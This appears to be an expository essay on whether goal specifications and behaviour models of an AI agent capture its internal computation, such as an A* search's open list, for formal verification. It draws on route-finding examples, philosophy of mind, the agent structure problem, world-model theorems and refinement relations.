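# Whether high-level behaviour models can capture an AI agent's internal computation for verification

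## Behaviour, internal state and the open list: a small example

An AI agent is a program that receives inputs from its surroundings and chooses actions in response. Verification means establishing in advance that the program has certain properties that people who rely on it need. A verifier can describe the agent by its goal (the outcomes it must bring about), by the sequences of actions it produces, or by the computation that produces those actions. Descriptions of goals and actions are usually shorter and easier to obtain, and much ordinary software testing uses nothing else. Even a very small program can raise the question of how much of the computation they capture.

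The agent in this example is a program that finds routes on a road map. The map has five towns, S, A, B, D and G, and the agent has to get from S to G. One-way roads lead from S to A (cost 2), B (cost 3) and D (cost 5). Roads also lead to G from A (cost 5), B (cost 3) and D (cost 4). There are no other roads, so the agent has three possible routes: S-A-G with a total cost of 7, S-B-G with 6 and S-D-G with 9. S-B-G has the lowest cost.

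### What a verifier can describe

A *trace* is the sequence of inputs an agent receives and actions it takes in one run. On this map, a trace might be the request "S to G" followed by the actions "drive to B" and "drive to G". The agent's *behaviour* is the set of all traces it can produce, with their probabilities if chance is involved. The size of that set depends on the agent's surroundings as much as on the agent. A route-finder with no randomness has a single trace if the map and request never change, but infinitely many if it can be given any map.

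A *behaviour model* is a simplified description that should reproduce the agent's behaviour but not its inner steps. It may be an automaton, a Markov chain (a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities) or a policy (a rule that assigns an action to each situation). The policy "at S drive to B, at B drive to G, at G stop" is a complete behaviour model for an agent whose only trace is the one above.

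A *goal specification* states which outcomes the agent must bring about or avoid, but not how. One example is "Reach G at the lowest possible cost". Even this short specification combines different kinds of claims. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) lists three guarantees of an optimal planning program: its plans are correct, no cheaper plan achieves the goal, and any task it reports as unsolvable has no solution. An outsider can check the first by following the plan and adding up the costs. The second is harder to check because it concerns every plan that the program did not return.

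*Internal state* is everything the agent stores that is not visible in its inputs and actions. For a route-finder, this can include half-explored routes, running totals and estimates.

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) describe a typical formal verification procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to be checked, and answers yes or no. If the answer is no, the procedure usually also gives an error trace, which is an execution that violates the property. Some tools provide a proof or certificate with a yes answer. The paper uses "formal verification" broadly enough to include simulation methods that search for violations on a best-effort basis. In a stricter usage, verification means establishing, by proof or with a stated statistical guarantee, that a system has a stated property.

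Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and checking the results. One bad run refutes a property, but good runs only raise confidence in it unless the possible inputs are few enough to test them all. If the map is fixed, there is only one request and the program has no randomness, a tester can run it once and compare the result with the three sums above to determine whether it returns the cheapest route. No finite number of runs can show that it does so for every possible map, so the verifier needs an argument about how the program works.

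### Two lists

That argument has existed since 1968 for one family of route-finders. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced the A* (pronounced "A-star") algorithm at the Stanford Research Institute, where researchers were building Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its own actions. At the time, mathematicians had procedures that guaranteed a minimum-cost path, but they were less concerned with computing effort. Writers of heuristic programs used knowledge about a particular problem to save effort, but generally could not guarantee a minimum-cost path. A* used such knowledge to save effort while still guaranteeing a minimum-cost path.

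Search algorithms of this kind work on *states*. Here, a state means being in a particular town and is unrelated to the agent's internal state. To *expand* a state is to generate its successors, which on the map means looking up the roads out of a town and noting where they lead. The *open list* contains the states that the search has found but not yet expanded. The *closed list* contains those it has already expanded, which helps the program avoid repeating work.

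*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture course at the University of Basel (Helmert, 2026), adds the *search node*, a record of a state together with the path cost so far and a pointer to the previous node. When the search reaches the goal, the program follows the pointers back to the start to recover the route. The open list needs only two operations, inserting a new node and removing the next one to expand. The algorithms in this family differ mainly in which node they remove next.

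Helmert notes that not every search algorithm uses all of these structures, and that some keep them only implicitly, for instance on the processor's call stack. A verifier may therefore find no variable named "open" in the code, even though the program searches. Helmert also notes that a well-written search program processes up to about 30 million states per second on a single processor core. At that speed, nobody reads the lists as they change on a problem of realistic size, though doing so is easy with five towns.

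### A* on the map

A* chooses the next town by estimating the length of a complete route through each open town n. The estimate is f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g(n) is the length of the shortest route to n found so far and h(n) estimates the distance remaining from n to the goal. Computing h(n) requires outside knowledge about the problem. Hart and colleagues suggest the airline distance, since no road between two cities can be shorter than the straight line. A* always takes the open town with the smallest f. If that town is the goal, the search stops. If not, A* closes the town, expands it, and puts its successors on the open list.

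The estimates for this map are h(S) = 5, h(A) = 3, h(B) = 3, h(D) = 4 and h(G) = 0. The true remaining costs are 6, 5, 3, 4 and 0, so no estimate is too high. The run looks like this:

| Step | Town taken | Open list afterwards, with f = g + h | Closed list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | S: 0 + 5 = 5 | empty |
| 1 | S | A: 2 + 3 = 5; B: 3 + 3 = 6; D: 5 + 4 = 9 | S |
| 2 | A | B: 3 + 3 = 6; G through A: 7 + 0 = 7; D: 5 + 4 = 9 | S, A |
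| 3 | B | G through B: 6 + 0 = 6; D: 5 + 4 = 9 | S, A, B |
| 4 | G | D: 5 + 4 = 9 | S, A, B, G |

After step 2, the open list already contains a complete route to G with cost 7. A* does not return it, because B has a lower f. Instead, it expands B and finds a route to G with cost 6. The new entry for G replaces the old one, and G's pointer changes from A to B. At step 4, A* removes G from the open list and returns S-B-G. D is still on the list with f = 9. A* never expanded D, so it never looked up the road from D to G.

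Even these contents depend on how the algorithm is programmed. When Helmert's version finds a shorter path, it leaves the old entry in the queue instead of overwriting it, and discards duplicates only when they reach the front. This program finishes with two entries on its open list, D at 9 and the abandoned route to G at 7. It is still A* by any ordinary standard, and it returns the same route.

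### Why the estimate must never be too high

Hart and colleagues proved that if h(n) never exceeds the true remaining cost from n, and every road's cost is at least some fixed positive amount, A* returns a lowest-cost path on every map where one exists. They called an algorithm with this guarantee *admissible*, a term now also used for estimates that are never too high.

Let C be the cost of the cheapest route. Until A* stops, the open list always contains at least one town on a cheapest route with a correct g. This is the first town along that route from S that the search has not closed at its correct cost. It is on the open list because expanding its predecessor put it there with the correct g. Its f is at most C, because f adds to g an estimate of the remaining cost that is not too high. If the goal is on the list by a more expensive route, its f is that route's full cost, which is more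 than C. A* takes the smallest f first, so it cannot pick the more expensive route while the other town is waiting. After step 2 in the table, B was that town, and its f of 6 kept G, with an f of 7, from coming off the list.

One bad estimate is enough to break this. Suppose h(B) were 5 instead of 3, the actual cost of the road from B to G. Then f(B) would be 8. After expanding A, the program would find G at 7 ahead of B at 8 in the open list, stop, and return S-A-G. The driver would get a valid route that costs one more than necessary, and the route would not reveal the bad estimate that caused it.

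The proof is also about the algorithm, and a program can fail to implement the algorithm correctly. Helmert (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, listed common bugs in A* programs. One is to test for the goal when a town goes onto the open list instead of when it comes off. On the map above, a program with that bug would stop during step 2 and return S-A-G, with a total of 7. The same bug would affect Helmert's own worked example, a search from Arad to Bucharest on a road map of Romania. Bucharest first appears on the open list at 450, by way of Fagaras. A correct A* continues because Pitesti has an f of 417, and it ends with a route of 418.

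Many maps would not expose the mistake. If the road from A to G had a cost of 3 instead of 5, S-A-G would be the lowest-cost route, with a total of 5, and the faulty program would return it. A tester who chose only maps like this one would see only correct answers. Helmert comments that such bugs "can remain undetected for a long time".

### The same route without estimates, and without search

A second agent runs uniform-cost search, which is A* with every estimate set to zero, so it takes towns in order of g alone. Zero is never too high, so the guarantee still holds. Hart and colleagues describe using zero estimates as assuming that any open town might be arbitrarily close to the goal. Uniform-cost search is better known as Dijkstra's algorithm, and Felner (2011) calls the two logically equivalent in *Dijkstra's Algorithm versus Uniform Cost Search or a Case Against Dijkstra's Algorithm*.

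| Step | Town taken | Open list afterwards, with g | Closed list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | S: 0 | empty |
| 1 | S | A: 2; B: 3; D: 5 | S |
| 2 | A | B: 3; D: 5; G through A: 7 | S, A |
| 3 | B | D: 5; G through B: 6 | S, A, B |
| 4 | D | G through B: 6 | S, A, B, D |
| 5 | G | empty | S, A, B, D, G |

Uniform-cost search expands the same towns as A* in the first three steps. It then also expands D, because D's g of 5 is less than G's 6. It finds the third route to G, with a cost of 9, and discards it because it already has one with a cost of 6. The program returns S-B-G, and its open list is empty. Without estimates, it needs one more expansion than A*. The difference would generally be greater on a larger map, since higher estimates that stay below the true cost usually let A* expand fewer towns.

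The third agent looks up its route in a stored table instead of searching for it. The table has one row, which gives S-B-G as the answer to the request "S to G". The program has no open list, no closed list, no values of g, h or f, and no road costs. The row would be the same whether the person who filled it in ran A*, added up the costs of the three routes by hand, or guessed.

### One answer, three histories

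The three agents produce the same trace for this map and request. This is the only case they can face in this small world, so they also have the same behaviour. The three-line policy given earlier models that behaviour perfectly, and each agent meets the goal specification. The policy also comes close to describing the stored table's mechanism, but it leaves out nearly all of the computation in the other two agents. It doesn't show that A* finished with D unexpanded, while uniform-cost search finished with nothing left to expand.

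The match depends on what a trace includes. If it recorded running time, the extra expansion in uniform-cost search might show, although that expansion would take about 30 nanoseconds at the speed Helmert gives. The match also depends on the world staying this small, since a closed road could make the table behave differently from the two agents that search.

A verifier might ask whether S-B-G is a cheapest route on this map, or whether the agent would return a cheapest route on every map. Someone planning to deploy the agent might care more about what it does if a user interrupts it halfway and then lets it continue, since the stored lists could affect its later actions. A sceptical customer might want an outsider to be able to confirm, without trusting the program, that no cheaper route exists, and would have to ask whether anything the agent stored can provide the evidence. Others might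 ask about the stored contents themselves, such as whether the agent considered going through D and, if so, what it had recorded about D when it settled on B.

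## What a goal specification implies about the process inside

People often describe systems by their goals. A driver who knows that a navigation program finds the shortest route can predict its answer on a small map without knowing how the program searches. Three well-known accounts explain why such descriptions work, and they differ in how much they imply about the process that produces the behaviour.

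### Knowledge, stances and levels

In *The Knowledge Level* (1982), Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, proposed adding a level to those computer engineers already used to describe machines. The existing levels ran from circuits up to programs and data structures, which Newell called the symbol level. At the knowledge level, which sits above the symbol level, an agent has goals, possible actions and knowledge. A single law, which Newell called the principle of rationality, predicts what the agent does: it takes actions that it knows will further its goals.

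Knowledge in Newell's sense is whatever an observer can attribute to the agent so that the principle yields the agent's behaviour, rather than a data structure. An observer could attribute the same knowledge of roads and costs to all three route-finding agents in the five-town example, although the one with the stored table contains no costs. Newell valued the knowledge level because it lets an observer predict behaviour without modelling the processing. But he held that such predictions are only approximate, because a real machine cannot work out everything that follows from what it has stored. On a map with a million towns, a program may run out of memory before it finds the route that its knowledge implies, and only a description at the symbol level can explain why.

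The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed a similar idea from 1971 onwards, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He distinguished three ways to predict a system: from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he called the intentional stance. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and extensively, so attributing a belief to it does not imply that it stores a matching sentence. In *Brainstorms* (1978) he told of a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program thought it should bring its queen out early. The remark helped to predict the program's play, but the tendency came from many parts of the program working together, and nothing in the code stated such a rule.

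In *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett argued that a system's internal make-up must meet severe constraints for the intentional strategy to work on it across many circumstances. He left open what those constraints are.

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, separated the questions more sharply in *Vision* (1982). A theory at his computational level states what a system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. A theory at the level of representation and algorithm states how the system encodes its inputs and outputs and the steps it uses to turn one into the other. A theory at the level of implementation describes the hardware. In Marr's example of a cash register, the computational theory is addition, but the register might use decimal or binary numerals, and each allows different procedures. He regarded the levels as only loosely connected, so a theory of what a system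 computes usually leaves several algorithms possible.

Marr's scheme places "find the cheapest route" at the computational level. The open list belongs to the level of representation and algorithm, as does the difference between a version of A* that overwrites an old entry for G and one that keeps it as a duplicate. On all three accounts, an observer can therefore describe a system's goal correctly and still know little about its steps.

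### Goals that generate proof obligations

Engineers can use goals for proof as well as prediction. *Agent Design with Goal Decomposition Trees* (Mermet, Simon and Zanuttini, 2008) presents a method in which a designer arranges an agent's goals in a tree. The tree generates *proof obligations*, statements that someone must prove before relying on the agent. Each goal has a satisfaction condition, a formula that is true when the agent has achieved it. Operators link a goal to its subgoals, for instance by running them in sequence or repeating one until the parent's condition holds. The leaves are single actions.

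In one of their examples, an agent at position (x, y) has to reach a target cell (xt, yt) on a grid. The main goal, *reach*, has the condition x = xt and y = yt. The agent pursues it by repeating a subgoal, *move*, whose condition is that the distance d to the target has decreased. Within *move*, the agent can step horizontally when x differs from xt and vertically when y differs from yt.

The obligations for *reach* have to establish that the repetition stops, and that it stops at the target. The designer supplies a *variant*, a quantity that falls with every repetition and cannot fall forever. Here it is |x − xt| + |y − yt|, the number of columns plus the number of rows still to cross. The designer must prove that the agent is at the target when the variant is 0, which is obvious, and that every *move* lowers the variant. Mermet and colleagues point out that the second proof depends on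 how the designer defines d. If d is the same sum, there is nothing left to prove. If d is the straight-line distance, the obligation fails, because a jump from a cell five columns away to a cell three columns and three rows away would shorten the straight line from 5 to about 4.2 but raise the sum from 5 to 6.

The agent has no action that makes such a jump. The obligation still fails because it refers only to the condition of *move* and ignores the actions underneath. This omission is deliberate, since it lets a designer replace one part of the tree without verifying the rest again. Any component that achieves the condition of *move* will do, including a look-up table or a program that runs A* before every step. The tree also lets the agent choose between a horizontal and a vertical step when both are available. All three shortest routes to a target two columns and one row away satisfy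 *reach*.

The method does allow an agent to have internal variables that only it may change. The designer can state invariants about them, which are conditions that every action must preserve. The variant must be one of these variables, but Mermet and colleagues let the designer add it during the proof. We therefore learn little about how the agent chooses its moves from finding a variant in a verified design.

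In another of their examples, a robot has to end up on the second-to-last square of a row. It drives right until something blocks it, then moves back one square. It crosses the target square on the way, so its goal is briefly true, but nothing inside the robot registers this.

A designer could also declare an open list as an internal variable and state an invariant about its contents. The tree would then constrain the open list, but only through the added invariant, because the condition x = xt and y = yt does not constrain the list.

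### Why the goal leaves the open list undetermined

These examples suggest a general argument:

1. A goal specification restricts only which outcomes may follow from which situations.
2. Two programs can meet the same restriction in every situation while their open lists differ, or while one of them has no open list.
3. If the specification determined the contents of the open list, every program that met it would have the same contents when it returned its answer.
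4. Therefore, a goal specification does not determine the contents of the open list.

The first premise follows from the definition of a goal specification. Uniform-cost search and A* with admissible estimates support the second, because both return a lowest-cost route on every map but they finished the five-town map with different open lists. Extending the specification to more maps would not distinguish them.

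A time or memory limit might rule out some algorithms. Suppose the specification also required an answer within 10 milliseconds, using no more than a megabyte of memory. On a large map, this could exclude uniform-cost search because it expands more nodes than A*. The specification would still allow every version of A* that met the limits, and those versions can differ in what they leave on the list.

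The conclusion is only about what a specification logically implies. Knowing that a program achieves a goal may still make some internal processes much more likely than others. For example, someone who buys a commercial navigation program can reasonably bet that it uses search. Whether such a bet has a principled basis depends on what other processes could produce the same behaviour.

### Block's look-up table

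The philosopher Ned Block described the extreme alternative in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against the view that a machine is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever a person types, as in Alan Turing's test. Block imagined a test lasting one hour. People type at a limited speed, so only finitely many conversations could fit into the hour. Suppose that programmers write down and store every conversation in which the machine's replies are sensible.

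When the judge types an opening remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After each later remark, it finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and again prints the next line, until the hour is over. All its answers are sensible, but the programmers did all the thinking when they compiled the list. Block concluded that the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it.

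Whether a machine is intelligent is harder to settle than whether it has an open list, and some philosophers reject Block's verdict on intelligence. The argument about open lists relies only on his construction, a table that can reproduce any behaviour that lasts a limited time and has a limited range of possible inputs. As the machine runs, the only part of its internal state that changes is its record of the conversation so far, which is already in the trace.

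The obvious objection to a lookup table is its size. Block replied that his argument required only that the machine be logically possible. The objection has more force for verification, which deals with machines that exist. A page of code for A* can find the shortest route from one fixed town to another on any map, but a table that did the same would need an entry for every map. If every ordered pair of towns has either no road or a road with a whole-number length from 1 to 9, there are ten possibilities for each pair. Five towns have 20 ordered pairs and therefore 10^20 maps. Ten towns have 90 pairs and 10^90 maps, more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

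So the one-row table in the five-town example is a realistic program only because its world is small. When the number of possible situations is huge, a short program can't hold a table of all the answers, and something inside it must compute them.

### The agent structure problem

The best reply to the argument from different programs starts from the possibility that only systems that contain a search can perform well in many environments while staying within a limited size. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, posed the general question in 2019: "does agent-like behavior imply agent-like architecture?" (quoted in Altair, 2024, *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*). Researchers call this the agent structure problem.

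A look-up table seems to be a counterexample to the conjecture that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. One defence is that somebody had to produce the table, and perhaps the only practical way to do so is to run an agent that searches. The conjecture would then be that agent-like architecture must exist either in the program or somewhere in its causal history. This version is easier to defend but less useful to a verifier. If a programmer ran A* on another computer last year and saved the result, the deployed program has no open list, even though the earlier run did.

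In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), John Wentworth hoped to show that a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states very probably contains a world model, which represents its surroundings, and a search process that consults the model. In the comments, Thane Ruthenis argued that such a system has to predict disturbances and counteract them in advance, including kinds it has never met. An ordinary thermostat doesn't need this ability, but it would if it had to hold a room's temperature against a hostile civilisation. Ruthenis therefore wanted the premise to require *robust* steering, and Wentworth replied that he had meant to include that.

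In the same discussion, Alex Flint objected by describing a planner that has no separate world model. It starts with some plan and repeatedly samples a batch of possible world models. It scores each model by how well it fits the evidence, then adjusts the plan slightly towards what would work better if that model were true, giving more weight to models with better scores. Flint argued that this should arrive at the same plan as an agent that first settles on a view of the world and then plans, even though the computer's memory never contains a model that represents the agent's overall view. Flint conceded that the design would generally need more computation, and suggested that the most efficient version might have to separate modelling from planning, though nobody in the discussion proved that it must.

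Altair, who led a team of six on the problem at the research programme AI Safety Camp, tried to state it precisely enough for a proof. He uses "policy" for anything that might or might not be an agent, and divides the world into a policy and an environment. At each step, the policy receives an observation, updates its memory and produces an action, and the environment changes in response. The formalism then proceeds as follows:

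- Choose a class of environments and a class of policies, and run every policy in every environment for a time t.
- Give each policy a number for its overall performance, and keep only those that fall short of ideal performance by at most some amount ε.
- Keep only policies whose description is no longer than a limit L. This removes look-up tables, since a table needs a row for every sequence of observations and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time.
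- Measure how much agent structure each remaining policy has.

The desired theorem would give the least agent structure a remaining policy can have, as a function of L, ε and t. That minimum should rise as the policies run longer, the performance standard becomes stricter and the length limit tightens. The length limit must still allow at least one real agent, or no policy would perform well.

The environments also have to be varied. If they were all mazes without loops, a policy that followed the left-hand wall would always get out, even though it has no interesting structure.

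Altair acknowledges that he leaves the performance measure almost entirely unspecified and does not define the measure of agent structure, on which everything else depends. He provisionally describes an agent as having a world model, a representation of its values, and a planning module that "somehow identifies candidate actions" and predicts their results. He does not call the statement a conjecture, because most of the objects in it have only a type, such as "a function from policies to numbers". He also allows that some policies might perform perfectly in the limit with no agent structure at all, and says he would find a disproof equally exciting.

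The length limit rules out Block's table, but it does much less to identify an open list. The Bellman-Ford algorithm, which dates from the 1950s, finds cheapest routes without one. It stores a provisional cost for every town, 0 for the start and infinity for the rest. It then checks every road on the map and lowers a town's cost whenever a road gives a cheaper way to reach it. It repeats this sweep until nothing changes. On the five-town map, a first sweep that begins with the roads out of S gives A a cost of 2, B a cost of 3 and D a cost of 5, and lowers G to 7 and then to 6. The second sweep changes nothing, so the cheapest route to G costs 6.

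The textbook version of this program fits on a page and finds the cheapest route on every map that A* can handle, but it keeps no open list (the list of towns waiting for expansion). A short description and good performance on many maps are therefore not enough to infer an open list. Whether the program contains a "search" depends on a definition that the agent structure problem still lacks. If it doesn't, then a short description and good performance are not enough to infer search either.

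### What a general agent's policy reveals about its world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) addressed one part of the agent structure problem in *General agents contain world models*. They proved that anyone who can query a sufficiently general goal-directed agent can reconstruct how its environment works. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists generative video models and learned simulators among the things researchers call world models, but Richens and colleagues define the term narrowly. They use it to mean an estimate, with a known maximum error, of the probability that the environment moves from state s to state s′ when the agent takes action a.

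The environment is a *controlled Markov process*, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full state, and its policy is a deterministic function from the history so far and a goal to an action.

A simple goal is to be in a given state, or to take a given action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined into a sequence, whose *depth* is its number of subgoals, or into a set of alternatives, where achieving any one is enough. The theorem assumes that, for every such goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Here δ is the agent's maximum failure rate, and an agent with δ = 0 is optimal.

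In the proof, a questioner offers the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose action a in state s leads to s′ with probability 0.3, but the questioner doesn't know this probability. The questioner asks the agent to go to s and take action a ten times, and to achieve one of two results: s′ follows at most r times, or s′ follows more than r times. The agent must commit to one of these results with its first action.

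If r is 2, the chance of at most two successes is about 38%, so an optimal agent bets on more than two. If r is 3, the chance of at most three successes is about 65%, and the agent switches to the other bet. The switch at 3 out of 10 gives the questioner an estimate of 0.3. An agent that is less than optimal may switch a little too early or too late, which widens the range of possible values. In general, the error of the estimate P̂ satisfies

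|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

When P = 0.5 and the agent is optimal, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.01 at depth 5,001. If the agent's failure rate is 0.5, the bound at depth 51 rises only to about 0.14, so the error stays fairly small even for an agent that often fails, as long as it can pursue long sequences of subgoals.

For rare events, however, the error bound can exceed the probability being estimated. With P = 0.01 and an optimal agent at depth 51, the bound is about 0.02. Richens and colleagues note that such an agent need not have learned about improbable transitions. They also proved that an agent concerned only with the next step need not have learned any transition probabilities. Its policy can be optimal without placing any useful limit on what those probabilities are.

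The experiments applied a simplified version of the procedure to agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small artificial environment.

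Similar earlier theorems showed less. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality, they behave as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility, given some beliefs. Richens and colleagues point out that such a result need not reveal anything about what an agent has learned, because an observer can attribute a utility and a world model even to a policy that picks actions at random. In this respect Savage's theorem resembles Dennett's intentional stance. With the newer theorem, an outsider can recover probabilities from the agent and compare them with the real environment.

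### Search order and the open list

The conference proceedings list the paper under a stronger title, *General agents need world models*. "Contain" is more accurate than "need" because the theorem establishes that the policy contains enough information for an outsider to calculate the probabilities. Richens and colleagues state that the theorem does not show that the agent uses a model for any particular purpose, such as planning.

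Suppose a giant look-up table lists the right action for every history and every goal up to depth n. It meets all the assumptions about the agent, because these concern only competence. The questioner can offer it the same bets and extract the same probabilities, so Block's kind of machine also contains a world model in the theorem's sense. The theorem therefore supports only the part of the agent structure conjecture that concerns world models, and only in a sense of "world model" too weak to exclude a table.

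The method also cannot reveal an open list. Its only input is the agent's policy, so two agents with the same policy must yield the same result. Wherever one route is strictly shorter than all the others, A* and uniform-cost search return the same route, and no procedure given only those routes can distinguish their open lists. An open list also records how far a particular computation has got, whereas the method's output describes which states can follow which in the environment, and that description is compatible with every search order.

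In the five-town example, even the model of the environment recovered through the theorem would be incomplete. The theorem does not apply to the map as it stands, because no road leads out of G and the agent could never return for another attempt. Suppose the map had return roads and the agent could handle the theorem's full range of goals. Since each road always leads to the same town, every P is 0 or 1, the error bound is 0, and the questioner would recover the road network perfectly. But the road costs, which A* uses to order its open list, would still be missing, because the theorem's goals do not penalize detours.

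Two further papers relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows the agent to choose actions at random. The proof then requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent allowed to fail half the time could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin, which would reveal nothing. The paper also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough for agents that do not act at random. This greatly reduces the number of tasks the agent must be competent at, and the error shrinks faster, roughly as (log n)/n.

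The other extension concerns agents that cannot see the full state of their environment. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav recover a model of what the agent will observe, assuming that the questioner can reset the environment and recreate earlier histories. Cifuentes's proof does not require resets, and it works even if all states look identical to the agent. After its first action, the agent can achieve the best possible chance of success by moving at random, because it will eventually reach the right state and take the right action there. It only has to work out which of the two bets is more likely to succeed.

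An agent can therefore pass this test, and reveal the probabilities of its environment, without planning a route. Cifuentes warns that this result might not hold if the agent were penalised for taking a long time, since wandering is optimal only when delay carries no penalty. A route-finder that must minimise cost faces such a penalty, because every extra road adds to its total.

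## What it means for a model to capture a computation

A behaviour model is more detailed than a goal specification but less detailed than the program it describes. A verifier who proves something about the model needs to know whether the result also holds for the program. That depends on how closely the two correspond, which computer scientists describe using several standard relations.

These relations treat both the model and the program as *labelled transition systems*, which have a set of states, including an initial state, and labelled steps between states. In *Model-Checking Agent Refinement*, Aştefănoaei and de Boer (2008) apply this idea to agents, distinguishing visible steps, such as lifting a block, from silent steps, which happen inside the agent. Their traces contain only visible steps, because they are interested in "what we see and not how the agent thinks". For a route-finder,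 returning a route would be a visible step and expanding a town a silent one. In the examples below, accepting an instruction is also a visible step, and a run that stops early still has a trace.

### Two agents at a fork

Suppose a road leads from a depot to a fork. One agent, the early agent, picks a branch at random before it leaves, and at the fork it accepts only the instruction that matches its choice. Another, the late agent, leaves without choosing and accepts either instruction at the fork. Both have the complete traces "leave, left" and "leave, right", so an observer who records only traces can't tell them apart. If a dispatcher says "left" at the fork, the late agent will always accept, but the early agent will sometimes refuse.

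The weakest relation is *trace inclusion*, in which every trace of the program is also a trace of the model. Aştefănoaei and de Boer use this as their definition of refinement. Trace inclusion carries safety properties (nothing bad ever happens) from the model to the program. For example, if no trace of the model contains a turn before departure, no trace of the program does either. It does not carry liveness properties (something good eventually happens) such as "the agent eventually turns", because a program that never leaves the depot has only the empty trace, which the model also has.

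*Trace equivalence* requires the program and the model to have the same traces. A safety property then holds for both or for neither, so a violation in the model is also a violation in the program. The early and late agents are trace-equivalent.

*Simulation* compares the two systems step by step. A model simulates a program if we can pair their states so that the initial states form a pair and every visible step of the program can be matched. This means that when the two are in paired states and the program takes a visible step, the model can take the same step and reach a state paired with the program's new state. The version for agents also allows either system to take silent steps along the way.

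The late agent simulates the early one because it can match whichever turn the early agent has chosen. The reverse does not hold, because the early agent has committed to one branch once it leaves, and the late agent can still take the other.

Besides safety properties of traces, simulation preserves any property about what all possible continuations must avoid, at any point in a run. One such property is "once the agent has left, at least one branch is closed to it". This property holds for the early agent, so it holds for every program that the early agent simulates. Trace equivalence doesn't preserve it, because the late agent has the same traces as the early agent but lacks the property.

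Simulation in one direction implies trace inclusion but not trace equivalence. Simulation is stronger than trace equivalence only when each system simulates the other.

*Bisimulation*, which David Park defined in 1981, is stronger still. It requires a single pairing of states such that, from any paired states, either system can match the other's step and the two arrive at paired states again. Two systems can simulate each other without being bisimilar. For example, a third agent might decide at random, before leaving, either to commit to the left branch or to keep both branches open. It and the late agent simulate each other. But when the third agent leaves committed to the left, the late agent can only match this by leaving with both branches open. The late agent can then turn right but the third agent can't, so their states can't be paired.

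The property "after leaving, the agent can always still turn right" separates them. It combines a claim about every run with a claim about what remains possible. If two systems are bisimilar, a property of this kind holds of one exactly when it holds of the other. Versions of bisimulation that skip silent steps are an exception, because they can treat a program that always answers as equivalent to one that might also compute silently forever.

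These relations differ because of choices that a trace does not show. Aştefănoaei and de Boer prove that trace inclusion is enough for simulation if the model is deterministic, meaning that the same visible step from the same state always leads to the same next state. A verifier can convert a nondeterministic model into a deterministic one, but the number of states may grow exponentially.

The three route-finders in the five-town example make no random choices and have the same single trace. If expansions are silent, A*, uniform-cost search and the stored table are therefore all bisimilar, even though the table has no open list. Internal state matters to bisimulation only when it affects what the agent can do next. The early agent's stored choice affects what it can do at the fork, but the open list doesn't affect what a route-finder can do on this fixed map.

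If expansions were visible, even trace inclusion would distinguish A* from uniform-cost search, because only uniform-cost search expands D. So for a verifier interested in the open list, which steps it observes can matter more than how strong a relation it uses.

### Refinement mappings

To prove that a program meets a more abstract specification, engineers often look for a function from the program's states to the specification's states. *The existence of refinement mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1991) gives conditions under which such a function can be found.

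A refinement mapping takes the program's initial states to initial states of the specification and leaves the visible part of each state unchanged. Each step of the program must correspond to a step of the specification or to no change. The mapping must also turn every run the program allows into a run that the specification allows, which includes meeting any requirement that something eventually happens. For safety properties, the verifier can then check one step at a time instead of whole runs.

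A program can meet its specification even when no function maps the program's states to the specification's. *Revisiting Auxiliary Variables* (Merz, 2017) gives an example with two systems that take in numbers and work out the largest so far. The specification stores every number and the implementation stores only the maximum, so after the inputs 3, 7 and 5, the specification holds all three and the implementation holds 7. An outsider sees the same results from both, but the maximum and the latest input don't tell us whether 3 was among the inputs, so we cannot calculate the specification's state from the implementation's.

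The remedy is a *history variable*, which records information about earlier states without affecting what the program does. If the verifier adds one that records all the inputs, the mapping becomes easy to define.

History variables don't help when the missing information is about the future. Suppose the early agent is the specification and the late agent is the program. The specification allows every trace of the late agent. But once the late agent has left the depot, a refinement mapping must assign it the state "committed to left" or "committed to right", and nothing in its past determines which. A *prophecy variable* holds a prediction of the coming turn, which the mapping uses to choose the state. The verifier must show that adding the variable does not rule out any visible run.

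In his notes on *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Lamport recalls that Jim Saxe found a simple example for which history variables were not enough. Saxe devised a more complicated rule to handle it, and Lamport introduced prophecy variables so that the ordinary method would work again.

Abadi and Lamport proved that these two kinds of variable are enough whenever the program really does implement the specification and three conditions hold:

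- The program's liveness requirements must not rule out any unfinished run that its individual steps allow.
- For any finite visible run, the specification must leave only finitely many possibilities for its hidden state.
- If a run looks acceptable from outside but its hidden states break the specification, some finite part of the run must already show this.

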